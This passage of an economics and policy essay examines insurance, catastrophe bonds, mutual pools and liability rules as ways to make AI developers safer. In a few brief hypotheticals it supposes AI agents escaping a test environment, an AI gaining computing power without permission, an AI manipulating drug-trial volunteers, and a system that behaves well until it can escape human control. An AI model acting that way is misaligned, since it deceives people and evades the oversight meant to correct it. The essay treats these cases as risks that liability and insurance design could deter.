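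In the last case the insurer only undoes the harm that insurance itself caused. To make the developer safer than it would have been without a policy, the insurer must correct some existing carelessness. Trout finds several possible causes of such carelessness in AI. Developers are racing for a huge market, rivals benefit from any safety research that one of them pays for, and young companies tend to be overconfident. Suppose the developer's board believes that the chance of an accident is only 0.2%, and that the precaution would cut it to 0.1%. The board expects the precaution to save $10 million, so it refuses to spend $30 million on it. If an insurer that knows the true figures then offers a $50 million discount for taking the precaution, the board changes its mind.

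But this board wouldn't buy the policy, because it thinks its expected loss with the precaution in place is $10 million a year, and the insurer wants at least $50 million to cover it. So the developers that could learn most from an insurer are among the least likely to approach one, unless investors or customers insist.

The size of the policy also limits what an insurer will do. Suppose an insurer covers $300 million of the $500 billion disaster described earlier. Cutting the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% saves the insurer 0.5% of $300 million, or $1.5 million a year. It might send an inspector to save that much, but it has no financial reason to care about the other $499.7 billion. An insurer with many AI customers would have more at stake and could spread the cost of its research across them, but it would still have a financial interest only in the losses its policies cover.

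Trout expects insurance to do the most good where accidents are rare, large and harmful to outsiders. When a product injures its buyers, other buyers go elsewhere, so the company already has a reason to be careful. Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. This seems right, but these are also the accidents that developers gain least from insuring against and that insurers most want to avoid covering. Trout accepts that the benefits won't come unless someone intervenes in the market.

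Trout's historical examples show that insurers can be very good at judging rare disasters. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, or one every four years across a hundred reactors. The latest government estimate was one for every 20,000 years of operation, or one every two centuries across the same number of reactors. According to Trout, the insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right and the government's did not. Workplace injury rates in the United States also halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable for injuries and insurers sent safety engineers into factories.

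In both cases, though, the law had created the demand for insurance. Fire insurance in eighteenth-century Philadelphia is a better precedent for a voluntary market. Fireproofing a house also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does, because it would have to pay the claims if those houses burned. Philadelphia's insurers encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. An insurer that covered a thousand businesses using the same AI model would have a similar reason to pay for testing the model, unless its policies excluded the model's failures.

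Trout and three of his co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He says he finished his own research on when insurance reduces harm before joining, and that the company didn't fund it. The company still benefits if governments and developers come to see insurance as a way to make AI safer.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

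Cyber insurance is the closest recent comparison because it also covers a fast-changing technology that insurers find hard to inspect. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance did little to make companies more secure, and they expect a similar result from AI insurance.

For years, companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so cyber insurers didn't know how often those attacks happened or what they cost. The figures insurers did collect became outdated as attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, took insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

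Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, in which a company might have to say whether it used two-step logins but not whether it had set them up properly. As a result, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security might get no discount. An insurer that insisted on a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that required only a questionnaire.

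Schwarcz and Wolff's most worrying evidence is that after an attack, insurers often sent in lawyers, who sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the customer's opponents used it in court. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but made it harder for anyone to learn how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that when a risk is this hard to measure, insurers end up limiting their customers' liability rather than the danger.

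Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they have agreed on precautions every customer should take, such as two-step logins. He also thinks the shortage of data matters less for AI than for nuclear power, because an insurer can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, whereas nobody can cause a meltdown just to gather data.

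He adds that crude prices can still help. Suppose an insurer can't tell safe AI agents from dangerous ones and charges every developer $1 for each hour an agent runs. A developer whose agents run for a billion hours pays $1 billion, so it has a reason to run them less. The charge discourages activity, which adds to the risk, but it doesn't reward care, because a developer whose agents are ten times safer pays the same rate. That developer may decide it is better off without insurance.

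Schwarcz and Wolff already account for better inspection. They expect AI insurers to hire technical firms to examine customers, but also expect customers and brokers to push for light checks. Inspection is also more limited when the customer is an AI developer. Trout explains that cyber insurers get much of their information from the big cloud companies that host their customers' systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly suggests that AI insurers get information from the companies that supply the models. That could work for a law firm that uses Claude, because Anthropic has records of how the firm uses it. It doesn't work when Anthropic is the customer, because the insurer would be relying on information from the company it is supposed to check.

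Trout largely concedes the point about lawyers. He says the only real remedy is for governments to require more openness and make it clearer who is liable. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could do well with some AI risks, such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are frequent, public and easy to count. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and neither expects a voluntary market to make the largest developers safe. The evidence is more encouraging for businesses that use AI, because insurers can see more of what they do and sell policies large enough to cover most of their potential losses.

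### Why insurers share too little data

Insurers would price AI risk more accurately if they pooled their accident records. An insurer that has seen 30 accidents can estimate how often they happen with a typical error of about 18%. Ten such insurers would all gain from combining their records, because with 300 accidents the error falls to about 6%.

An insurer that shares its records helps its competitors, and it can often benefit from theirs without sharing its own. Suppose there are ten insurers, and sharing costs each one $2 million a year in staff time and lost business but is worth $500,000 to each of the other nine. If all ten share, each gains $4.5 million from the others' records, or $2.5 million after its own costs. If one withholds its records while the others share, it keeps the full $4.5 million. Each insurer does better by withholding its records whatever the others do, so none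 of them share. Shared records are a public good, which means insurers can benefit from them without contributing. Competing sellers usually produce too little of such goods.

The insurers could open the database only to those that contribute. An insurer would then gain $2.5 million by contributing and nothing by staying out, so it would contribute if it expected enough others to do the same. With only three other contributors, it would lose $500,000. The others would also find it hard to catch an insurer that submitted its uninformative claims and withheld the revealing ones, so the arrangement can pass the joining test and still fail the fourth test.

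Insurers have cooperated before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was then starting fires, and cyber insurers already pool some of their data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar database for AI accidents, with shared definitions so that "agent error" means the same thing to every insurer. It also argues that AI data loses its value quickly because the technology changes fast. An insurer therefore gives away less by sharing its data, but also gains less from receiving other insurers' data.

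The existing records are a poor guide to many of the businesses that insurers want as customers. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI hardly appear. An insurer pricing a policy for an accountancy firm would learn little from a list of deepfakes and copyright claims.

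Schwarcz and Wolff think governments should require companies to report accidents rather than wait for insurers to collect the data. They point out that cyber insurers tried and failed to collect such data for more than twenty years, while regulators assumed that the private sector would manage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents, so both sides of the dispute agree on this. A reporting law would let insurers price coverage with less guesswork, though it would not make anyone buy it.

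### Catastrophe bonds

A developer that can't get enough cover from insurers could turn to other investors. A catastrophe bond, in the form that AI Frontiers proposes for AI, would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, whose only job is to hold money for the bond.
2. Investors such as hedge funds pay in, say, $100 million, and the vehicle keeps it in safe assets.
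3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon.
4. If the disaster described in the contract happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the $100 million to pay for the damage. If it doesn't happen before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

A contract can define its trigger, the event that releases the money, in several ways. It can require a court award of damages, which is accurate but may leave victims waiting for years. It can instead use something measurable, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power without permission. That pays quickly but may miss the real disaster. If the AI system shuts down a power grid using less computing power than the set amount, victims get nothing because the investors keep their money.

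A third kind of trigger releases the money when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about whose AI was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful, since a rival's accident can trigger the bond as easily as its own. AI Frontiers suggests combining two of these triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling on liability would release it.

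Catastrophe bonds solve the compliance problem unusually well because investors hand over everything they could owe before any disaster, so the payout doesn't depend on their willingness to pay later. An ordinary insurer has to find the money after the disaster, when it has the most to gain by disputing the claim and might be bankrupt. The escrow account for pool members uses the same idea, but the bond secures the full amount in advance. The developer also has little reason to stop paying the coupon, because it would lose its protection. The bond needs an ordinary contract court only to settle disputes over whether the trigger has happened.

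This certainty is expensive. A catastrophe bond needs a dollar set aside for every dollar of cover, whereas an insurer whose customers have independent accidents can safely promise far more than it holds, because they won't all claim at once. Investors also want to be paid much more than their expected losses. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which at a coupon of 10% to 14% would buy between $350 million and $500 million of cover in total. That is $70 million to $100 million for each developer, less cover than OpenAI already had in 2025 if the higher reports are right. AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion is only 1% of the $500 billion disaster.

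The price is high partly because investors lack information about the risk. In AI Frontiers' formula, the coupon equals the expected loss plus a multiple of it, and the multiple has been higher for risks that investors understand badly. With a multiple of 5, a careful developer with a 1% expected loss should pay 6% a year, and a careless one with a 3% expected loss should pay 18%. If investors can't tell them apart and expect equal numbers of each, they charge both 12%. That doubles the careful developer's price, and if cover is worth only 10% to it, it won't issue a bond. Once investors realise that only careless developers are left, they raise the price to 18%. Some careful developers might still buy at 12% because they fear ruin, but investors will always wonder whether a developer wants cover because it knows its risk is high.

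AI Frontiers proposes an independent safety index, like a credit rating, that would lower the coupon for safer developers. It would draw on tests by outside organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and on audits that developers would have to publish. A good index would restore some of developers' reason to take precautions. Its quality would depend on how much access developers gave the testers, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to limit that access.

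Bond investors may also be worse than a single insurer at supervising developers. If fifty funds each hold 2% of a bond, a fund that spends $1 million investigating the developer gets only 2% of the benefit. Most funds would probably rely on the index instead and spread their money across many bonds.

### Using directors' insurance to enforce the White House accord

Some people hope insurers can enforce promises that the law does not. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company doesn't break any law by ignoring it.

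David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could give the accord some force. Companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect senior people who are sued personally over how they ran the business. Sacks pointed out that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny this cover.

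Suppose an engineer reports that a company's AI agents can get out of their test environment, and the executives read the report but carry on. The agents then damage other businesses, the share price halves, and shareholders sue the executives for ignoring a danger they knew about. If the insurer can refuse to pay, the executives might have to pay the legal fees and any damages themselves. Executives who could lose their homes may take a warning more seriously than a company with $131 billion would. This threat needs no new law, because the insurer has a financial reason to search for the report, and a court would decide whether the policy lets it refuse to pay.

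Executives who could lose cover because of a written warning would rather not receive one. They can ask staff to raise problems by telephone, or have lawyers handle every safety concern, as some companies did after cyber attacks. A company that never signed the accord might have no written warnings for an insurer to find. Signing could therefore make its directors' insurance less reliable, which gives the company a reason not to sign.

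Competition between insurers would also weaken the threat. Executives choose their company's insurer, and they will prefer a policy that still pays after an internal warning. Marsh has said it will recommend that clients move away from insurers that exclude AI, and a broker could also steer clients away from insurers that won't pay after a warning. A rich company can also promise to pay many of its directors' legal costs itself, so losing insurance would hurt directors most when the company had run out of money or the law stopped it from paying.

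An insurer could make better use of the accord before an accident than after one. It could charge less for directors' cover if the external auditor confirms that the company follows the accord, and state in the policy that executives who pass on a warning and act on it keep their cover, while those who bury it lose theirs. Insurers would have a selfish reason to sell such a policy if companies that follow the accord face fewer lawsuits, but nobody can know yet whether they will. Until then, an insurer that insists on these terms may lose the customer to one that doesn't.

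## Mutual pools that developers could form by choice

Developers that can't buy enough cover could insure one another through a mutual. Like market insurance, a voluntary mutual rests on self-interest in the looser sense. Shipowners, nuclear operators and tanker owners have formed pools against rare, very large losses, and their experience is the best guide to whether AI developers would do the same.

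### Shipowners' clubs

In 1854 Britain's Merchant Shipping Act exposed shipowners to large new claims for injuries and property damage. Insurers didn't want to cover these claims because one disaster could ruin an insurer and there were too few past claims to set a price. The following year, shipowners founded their own club and agreed to share one another's claims (Afroze, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, 2026). Its successors are the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve of them make up the International Group of P&I Clubs, which covers about 90% of the world's oceangoing tonnage (Intelligent Insurer, *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27*, 2025).

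The clubs split a large claim into layers. Circulars from the UK P&I Club and from another member of the group, Skuld's *Renewal Update 2 policy year 2026/27* (2025), give the current amounts:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly commercial reinsurers |
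| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" policy |
| Above $3.35 billion | Shipowners, through a call |

A $500 million claim therefore costs the shipowner's club $10 million, the clubs as a group $90 million, and the reinsurance layer $400 million. The clubs jointly own an insurer, Hydra, which takes back some of the reinsurers' risk. Hydra bears roughly the first $104 million of each year's claims on the lowest reinsurance layer, according to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

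The system recently faced its hardest test, after the container ship Dali brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. Insurance Business' *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* puts the likely loss above $2.8 billion, enough to reach the overspill policy. One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, but the clubs had $6.8 billion in spare reserves and could cover the gap until it changed its mind. Without those reserves, they would have had to make a call on shipowners all over the world. Because the clubs used money they had already collected, we still don't know how willingly shipowners would pay an enormous call.

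They would have good reasons to pay. A call is a contractual debt that a court can enforce, and a club can withdraw cover from a member that defaults. Most major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, so an owner that lost its cover would also lose much of its business. A member that leaves the club still owes its share of later calls for the years when it belonged, or pays a lump sum to settle them.

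The law supports the clubs. It made shipowners liable, and Afroze notes that many countries now require ships to carry this kind of insurance. But no law made shipowners form a club in 1855. They formed one because they had a new liability that nobody would insure.

Even this successful pool has trouble with correlated losses. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2026/27* shows that reinsurers cap their total yearly payout for two kinds of risk once a claim passes $750 million. In Skuld's circular, the exceptions to the group's unlimited cover are malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, which could hit hundreds of ships at once. Much of the risk in an AI pool would also be correlated.

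### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities found that the public and the regulators blamed the whole industry, so a careless operator in one state could ruin a careful one in another. Much of Trout's account relies on *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1996 history of what followed. In an early sign of the new attitude, other plant owners pressed the owner of Three Mile Island and the reactor's manufacturer to settle a lawsuit the owner had brought, after damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court.

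The utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual, insures only INPO members and uses the inspections to help set premiums. A badly run plant therefore costs more to insure, and its managers are embarrassed in front of their peers.

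NEIL pays mainly for its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant or the cost of buying electricity while the plant is shut. Other insurance covers harm to the public. A mutual for AI catastrophes would be harder to sell because its money would go mostly to strangers. If NEIL's funds run short, it can demand more money from its members, who owe it under ordinary contracts. Federal rules also require reactor owners to carry about $1 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, so a utility can't simply go without it.

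Peer pressure also needed some help from the state. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO sent them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs (Trout 2024). A letter from INPO alone might not have had that effect.

Trout argues that mutuals prevent accidents better than insurers owned by outside investors. He points out that an investor-owned insurer covered the utilities' liability before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many accidents that insurer prevented, and because peer inspection arrived at the same time as stricter regulation. Trout also says that the operators formed no mutual until after the accident, but some of them had founded Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1973 to cover damage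 to their own plants. The accident made the operators willing to be inspected by one another.

### The tanker owners' schemes

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil, much of which reached British and French beaches. The two governments had no easy legal way to recover their clean-up costs. In January 1969 seven oil companies launched the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). Each tanker owner that joined promised to clean up its own spills or repay governments for doing so, up to $100 per ton of the ship's size or $10 million, whichever was less.

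A companion scheme called CRISTAL followed in 1971. The owners of the oil cargoes paid into it, and it raised the compensation available for one spill to as much as $30 million.

Within a few years, pressure from customers had brought nearly all of the world's tankers into TOVALOP, although no law required it. The big oil companies owned many tankers and hired most of the others, and they wanted the ships they hired to be members. CRISTAL strengthened this preference because it paid only when the ship that spilled the oil belonged to TOVALOP, so an oil company that hired a non-member's ship to save money would have given up its own protection.

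But the industry was also trying to act before the law required it to. When TOVALOP began, governments were already negotiating a treaty on oil pollution, which they signed later that year. A second treaty in 1971 created an international compensation fund. The two took effect in 1975 and 1978, and stronger versions followed in 1996. The industry closed both voluntary schemes in February 1997, because by then they largely duplicated the treaties and gave governments that hadn't joined a reason to stay out. The schemes had lasted more than 25 years, but their founders had always expected the law to take over, and the "I" in CRISTAL stands for "Interim".

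### What people have proposed for AI

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and his co-authors sketch a non-profit mutual that would insure developers against catastrophes. It would also spread good practices, fund safety research and inspect its members. It would work with commercial reinsurers, as NEIL does, but Trout and his co-authors don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the money. The members would have to provide a large part of it, with catastrophe bonds and a government backstop for losses they couldn't cover. The sketch leaves out how much each developer would pay.

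In his own article, Trout adds that members would elect the board, so each developer would have some say over its rivals' safety practices. Members could also lend engineers to the mutual, which would otherwise struggle to hire people who understand the newest models. He has in mind policies of $2 billion or more for each developer. From conversations with insurers, he expects the commercial market to charge 6% to 10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million.

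Afroze proposes separate pools for AI used in finance, in healthcare, and in hiring and managing staff. Each pool would include both the companies that sell AI systems and those that use them. Members would elect a board to set the rules, and professional managers would run the pool day to day. A member would pay more if its AI affected more people and less if it could show good safety practices, such as regular audits. Victims would claim directly from the pool without having to prove fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had broken the pool's rules.

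The layers follow the shipowners' example. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. This works well if a hospital's AI and a bank's AI fail for different reasons. If both run on the same model and it fails everywhere, all the pools would need help at once. Afroze's proposal doesn't rely on self-interest for long. The pools might start out voluntary, but membership would become compulsory for large users and sellers of AI, such as an employer that makes more than 10,000 hiring and staffing decisions a year with it.

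### What pooling does to a $10 billion loss

Imagine five developers that each have a 2% chance every year of an accident costing $10 billion. Each expects to lose 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, in an average year. Hardly any year is average, though. In 49 years out of 50 a developer loses nothing, and in the other it loses $10 billion. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically spread around the average, is

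$10 billion × √(0.02 × 0.98) = $1.4 billion.

Now the five agree to split every loss equally. Each still expects to pay $200 million a year, because it pays a fifth of five times as many accidents. But its payments vary less. If n members have losses with a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the losses are unrelated and 1 means they always come together, each member's standard deviation is

$1.4 billion × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

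With five members and unrelated losses, this is $0.63 billion, less than half of what each member faced alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it is $1.08 billion, so the pool removes less than a quarter of the spread. Adding members would barely help, since even a thousand developers couldn't get the figure below $0.99 billion at that correlation.

A correlation of 0.5 means that when one developer has an accident, each of the others has a 51% chance of having one in the same year, instead of the usual 2%. This could happen if the developers copied the same flawed safety method, or if one criminal group attacked them all. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI developers.

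A company that is indifferent to risk gains nothing from joining the pool. It cares only about its average cost, which is $200 million a year either way, and joining adds the expense of running the pool. Economists often assume that large companies are indifferent to risk, because their shareholders can spread it themselves. An investor who owns shares in all five developers already bears part of each one's losses and doesn't need a mutual to spread them. So a designer has to find some other reason for a developer to join.

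### Avoiding bankruptcy

Pooling is worth more to a developer that the accident would bankrupt. Suppose each of the five would go bankrupt if it had to pay more than $5 billion. Alone, each has a 2% chance of bankruptcy every year. In the pool, a member owes $2 billion for each accident, so it goes bankrupt only if at least three of the five have accidents in the same year. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance is about 1 in 13,000.

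Correlation between developers' accidents removes much of the benefit. For example, the correlation is 0.5 if in half of all years the developers share the same weakness, so that either all of them have an accident or none does, and in the other half their accidents are unrelated. The pool then cuts a member's yearly chance of bankruptcy by half, to about 1%. If accidents were always unrelated, it would nearly eliminate that chance.

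Joining a pool also raises a developer's expected cost. On its own, a developer never pays more than $5 billion for its $10 billion accident, because bankruptcy frees it from the rest, so its expected cost is only $100 million a year. In the pool, with unrelated accidents, it pays almost the full $200 million, because the members together can compensate the victims properly. The extra $100 million goes to the victims. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if bankruptcy would also destroy something valuable that no creditor or victim would receive, such as a research team that would scatter. In this example, whatever is lost has to be worth about $5 billion, which seems plausible for a company with a leading model.

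But this argument fails for the biggest developers. Anthropic, with $131 billion in cash, would survive a $10 billion loss without help. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, and Trout considers it extremely unlikely that even $20 billion of liability would bankrupt any of them. They might value protection against a loss of several hundred billion dollars, but a pool of five companies could hardly provide it.

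### Research, inspection and a shared reputation

A company that doesn't fear bankruptcy may still want the services that come with insurance. Trout says this is why many large firms insure against losses they could bear themselves. A mutual could pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. If a project costs $200 million a year and saves each of five developers $60 million, none will pay for it by itself, but all gain if they pay $40 million each. Trout expects such a mutual to fund ways of testing and controlling existing models, but not speculative new ways of building AI, because these wouldn't reduce the risk from products it already insures.

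The strongest motive is probably protection from a rival's accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe at any of its four rivals would cut that by 10% because customers lose trust and governments step in. If each rival has a 2% chance of a catastrophe a year, the developer expects to lose about $3.9 billion a year from other companies' accidents, nearly 20 times what it expects to pay for its own. Inspections that halved the rivals' risk would be worth about $1.9 billion a year to it.

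However, a shared reputation gives the developer a reason to want the other four inspected, but no reason to be inspected itself. If the others form a mutual without it, it gets the same $1.9 billion without having to let inspectors in. The founders could announce that the mutual will start only if all five sign, but a developer that refuses can expect the other four to go ahead anyway, because they would still gain by inspecting one another.

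The shared loss also comes from public anger, which an insurance payout does little to calm, so the inspections, rather than the payout, protect a reputation. Developers could inspect one another without any insurance, as INPO's members do, although insurance gives the inspectors a useful penalty, a higher premium.

Trout sees another use for inspection by rivals, even if every developer means well. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and each decides alone whether to release it. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If a release required a majority of the five, the chance would be less than 1%. A mutual whose members vote on safety rules could reduce the problem, but a voluntary mutual can only refuse to insure a release, not prevent it.

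A mutual could also make safety standards worse. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the usual practice in its industry. If one developer invents a better safeguard and it becomes standard, every developer without it is easier to sue. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore prefer to bring the worst members up to the usual standard without raising that standard. Strict liability removes this incentive, because a developer then pays for the harm even if its precautions were standard.

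### The obstacles

Pools work best with many members of similar size, but there are only a handful of AI developers, and they differ greatly in size. If five developers split a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion, which would be trivial for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Shipping clubs deal with this by charging members in proportion to the size of their fleets, and an AI mutual could charge by revenue or by how much customers use each developer's models. But a developer that made 60% of the contributions would pay 60% of its own losses, so it would get little insurance. It would also want 60% of the votes, leaving the smaller members to pay into a pool that a rival controlled.

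Having few members also makes each member's calls large. By the formula for the largest voluntary call, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay a $2 billion call without a court only if membership were worth at least $222 million a year to it. A court that enforces contracts can make a solvent member pay more than it would choose to, but can't collect from a bankrupt one. The Dali case suggests that it would be better to collect most of the money in advance. Each developer would then have $2 billion sitting in safe assets that it could otherwise spend on computer chips.

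Developers will also hesitate to let rivals' engineers study their systems. Nuclear utilities had less to fear, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories and couldn't take one another's customers. Large law firms do compete for clients, yet they run mutuals. A mutual for AI developers could employ its own inspectors and forbid them to share what they learn with members, but the people best able to inspect advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them. Trout and his co-authors note that examining a model's internal workings after an accident raises concerns about trade secrets and security, and regular inspections would raise similar ones. Tests that look only at how a model responds to inputs would reveal less to rivals, but they would also give the insurer less information.

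Competition law is a more manageable problem. Rivals that meet to agree on prices and safety rules can look like a cartel, especially if their rules exclude a cheaper newcomer. Afroze and Trout both want legislators to protect a mutual from such claims. Developers already share some safety work through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, although Trout thinks it is still far from resembling INPO. Afroze notes that American states already supervise risk retention groups, which are insurers that companies with similar liabilities own together. A mutual that kept to insurance and safety, let any qualified developer join and left the prices of AI products alone would probably face less antitrust risk than one that told its members when to release a model, although the power to delay a release is also what would make a mutual most useful.

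Adverse selection is another threat, because equal sharing would overcharge the safest developer. NEIL and the shipping clubs deal with this by charging poor performers more, and the clubs can also refuse to cover them. Both have decades of records, but AI developers have very few, so the safest and the most reckless may both believe they are being overcharged. The shipping clubs' rule that former members still owe calls for past years would at least stop a developer from avoiding a bill by leaving just before it arrived.

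Finally, a large company may prefer its own captive insurer. According to Trout, a captive is cheaper to run, writes policies to suit its owner, can buy reinsurance directly and lets the owner disclose little to outsiders. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. Trout would forbid developers to use captives for catastrophic risks, which would require a law. A voluntary mutual could instead work with captives, much as each shipping club pays the first $10 million of a claim before the others contribute. If every developer's captive paid the first $1 billion, for example, the mutual would handle only larger accidents and would seldom need to know about small ones. But this wouldn't help with a developer that is content to bear the losses from larger accidents too.

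### Would a mutual form without a push?

Trout thinks the kind of mutual he wants is unlikely to form unless governments require developers to insure against catastrophes. The precedents partly support him, because in each case a shock came first. Shipowners acted after a new liability law, nuclear operators after a meltdown, and tanker owners after an oil spill, with a treaty on the way. None of these industries built its main pool or its inspection system simply because its members calculated that they would be better off.

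But the precedents also show that a shock can be enough to get companies to join, even without a law requiring it. The first shipping club needed only a liability that no insurer would cover, and most of an industry joined TOVALOP by contract. So Trout's prediction seems right for now, but less certain after a serious AI accident or a law that makes developers strictly liable. A mutual formed after a catastrophe can't help the people that catastrophe harmed, which is a good argument for forming one earlier.

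The tanker schemes also benefited from customers who could insist on membership, which AI developers lack. The oil companies could choose among hundreds of tankers, whereas a business that wants the best AI model has very few suppliers. Banks, large corporate customers and cloud companies could still refuse to deal with developers outside the mutual. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest cloud services and also develop AI, so they would be enforcing the rule against their competitors or their own AI divisions.

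The most likely voluntary mutual is therefore a small one. The shipowners began with a single club, and clubs began sharing claims with each other decades later. Five developers could each pay $100 million into a $500 million fund for accidents that insurers exclude, with inspections as a condition of cover. The fund would roughly match the most that Trout expects insurers to offer, but it would cover only 5% of one $10 billion accident. The inspections would also give members practice in examining one another.

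## Liability pools and guarantees that depend on law

Legislators can go much further than a small voluntary fund. They can make developers liable for more kinds of harm, require them to buy insurance, charge them for one another's accidents, and promise public money for any remaining losses. Each measure makes someone pay who would not do so out of self-interest, but each also creates new incentives.

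### Making developers liable

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI model usually has to prove negligence. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask narrow questions about negligence. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. A court would similarly ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who keep tigers.

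Trout would apply nuclear power's liability rules to AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer, not the cloud company that hosted the model or the hospital that used it. One $10 billion policy is then enough for a $10 billion accident, whereas if victims could sue all three companies, each might want its own policy, and insurers would have to provide $30 billion of cover. The hospital has less reason to be careful if it cannot be sued, but Trout cites research finding that users can do less to prevent accidents as AI becomes more autonomous.

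Bankruptcy already limits how much a developer can be made to pay, so a legal limit on liability gives developers less than it appears to. Trout suggests setting the legal limit well above what a developer could pay and requiring developers to carry insurance. He doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects it would only make them build less.

Weil rejects a liability limit for AI, arguing that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. A $200 billion limit wouldn't affect a developer that could pay at most $50 billion, because it would go bankrupt long before reaching the limit. But a developer that could pay $500 billion would lose its financial reason to care about harm above $200 billion. If the danger comes from building powerful models too fast, a rule that makes the largest companies build less may be working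 as intended.

Weil and Arnold argue in their comments for the Institute for Law & AI that legislators can't skip this argument by simply ordering developers to insure, because an insurer's premiums stop tracking the danger if its customers don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a law requires a $2 billion policy, and a developer has a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe at least that large. If victims always win in court, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, and a precaution that halves the risk saves it $10 million. If victims can prove negligence in only one case out of ten, the insurer expects to pay $2 million and the precaution saves it $1 million, so it has little reason to send an inspector even though the developer has obeyed the law.

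Strict liability can't cover every harm. Weil notes that nobody could sue over AI interference in an election, and that liability does little to encourage safety research, since every developer benefits from the research no matter who funds it. After some catastrophes, there would also be no courts left to hear a lawsuit.

### Damages for near misses

Because no company could pay for some catastrophes, Weil would charge developers earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. In his example, an AI system struggles to recruit volunteers honestly for a risky drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some fall seriously ill. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages because the accident showed that the company was using a system that deceives people, and a more capable system of that kind might do far worse.

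The size of each award depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, and the most that a court could collect from a developer and its insurers is $50 billion. If there are typically 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could add $5 billion to the damages for each near miss. The developer would then face the full expected cost of the catastrophe, and each award would be small enough to collect. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $500 billion, ten times what the court could collect.

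Weil accepts that his proposal would fail if near misses were rare, and says that governments might then have to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. The most worrying systems could produce few near misses. Weil describes an AI system that behaves well, giving no warning, until it has a chance to escape human control.

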